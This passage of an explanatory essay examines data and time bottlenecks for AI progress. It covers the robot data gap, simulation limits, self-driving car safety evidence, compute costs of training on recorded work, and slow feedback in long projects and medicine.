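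Farboodi and Veldkamp find that data alone can't keep an economy growing in the long run, because prediction errors can't fall below zero and some events are unpredictable. The exception is data used for research, where better predictions lead to inventions that build on earlier ones. A fixed amount of knowledge can then produce an improvement every year. By this reasoning, recordings of accountants would mostly give AI a one-time improvement in what it can do. Recordings of researchers could raise its rate of progress, as plans for AI to improve itself assume, but only if the AI learned enough from them to make its own discoveries.

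### Robots need another kind of record

Physical jobs have a larger data gap because ordinary video doesn't record the commands that would make a robot repeat a movement. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, notes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model at the time. The largest collection of robot demonstrations reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data.

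People made those demonstrations by remotely controlling a robot through tasks such as folding towels. Goldberg calculates that collecting 100,000 years of data at that rate would take 100,000 years. The number shows the size of the gap, but nobody expects the rate to stay the same. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in 17 years. Paying operators $20 an hour for all 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion, half as much as the recordings of 867 occupations. The robots would cost extra. A robot might also need much less data than a language model, particularly if it starts from a model that can already interpret images and instructions.

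Simulation can supply some of the missing experience. Goldberg says it works well for flying, walking and backflips, but poorly for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but researchers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional movements from it.

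Goldberg would rather collect data from robots as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the largest set of demonstrations, but it covers a narrow range of movements. At 5.5 years of data per year, a company would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data. Working robots could supply that much data soon enough to matter only if there were thousands of times as many of them, doing a much wider variety of jobs.

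Goldberg recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate how an arm should move, so that robots can work before they have much data. According to The Robot Report, roboticists disagree about whether to concentrate on this or on collecting more data. Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect humanoid robots to do factory work or even surgery within a few years. Depue thinks physical work is about three years behind software and mathematics, but doesn't explain the figure. Goldberg accepts that learned models will eventually do better than conventional engineering, but gives no date.

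### The slow example of self-driving cars

AlphaZero learned from its own experience and needed only four hours of training to master chess. Self-driving cars followed a similar path but took decades, according to a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited in Transformer. Safety and practical problems limited how quickly developers could try something, learn from it and try again.

Waymo now has what Goldberg calls a data flywheel. Its taxis collect data on every trip, and the company uses it to improve their driving and to teach them related skills, such as merging onto highways. Remote operators help when a car encounters something unfamiliar. Waymo could collect data this way only after its cars were good enough to carry passengers, so for years it had to gather data without a large commercial service.

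Showing that self-driving cars are safe is especially slow when the accidents in question are rare. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of accident once every 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take three years. Ten thousand cars would need less than four months, but few cities would allow that many before seeing the evidence. A major change to the software could also make some of the earlier miles irrelevant.

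How soon a new system can begin collecting data from real use depends largely on how much harm its mistakes do. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and the company can still sell their services. A self-driving car that crashed that often couldn't be allowed on public roads. An AI assistant that drafts emails is closer to the sorting machine, and one that prescribes medicine is closer to the car, so the email assistant should be able to gather data from use much sooner, even if both start with equally good recordings.

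### What would still take time

Computation would limit how much AI companies could do with the recordings. Suppose a model takes in one image from each second of the 555 million hours, and each image uses 250 tokens. The total would be about 500 trillion tokens, or 15 times what DeepSeek used for V4. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on all of it once would take

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^26 operations

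which is 60% of the estimate for Grok 4. A large company could afford this, and could save most of the computation by skipping images in which nothing changes. But it would also need chips for practice afterwards, and its customers would need chips to run the trained model. As in Farboodi and colleagues' model, people would keep many tasks that AI could do as long as AI cost more.

Long projects would still be hard to grade. If 1,000 recordings each show a four-month project, and the only grade is whether the project succeeded, a model has just 1,000 results to learn from. Reliably detecting that a habit raises the success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 400 projects with the habit and 400 without it, by the rule of thumb for comparing success rates. The whole collection would be enough to test one such habit well. An expert could help by grading individual decisions, but would have to guess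 which ones mattered.

Some results arrive slowly however well AI understands the work. Transformer gives the example of waiting 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. Researchers may find early signs that predict the result, but they would have to follow some people for a long time to confirm that the signs are reliable. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are clinical trials, development would still take six years even if AI did everything else instantly. Progress in medicine might speed up by more than this because AI could suggest more and better drugs, but no single drug would be ready sooner. Transformer says both sides of the argument mostly accept such delays.

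Recordings also can't contain what nobody knows. A reader of Depue's essay contrasts mathematics, where AI can draw on a large written literature, with predicting what happens inside a cell, where measurements are sparse and scientists don't understand enough to build a reliable simulation. Recording every biologist would give AI their skill at running experiments, but AI would still have to run new ones to learn what biologists don't yet know.

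Reed expects the same in business and war, as in his drone design example. He suggests that AI companies may have to take over industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves. They would then get data without needing another company to share it, but only as fast as customers buy and products succeed or fail.
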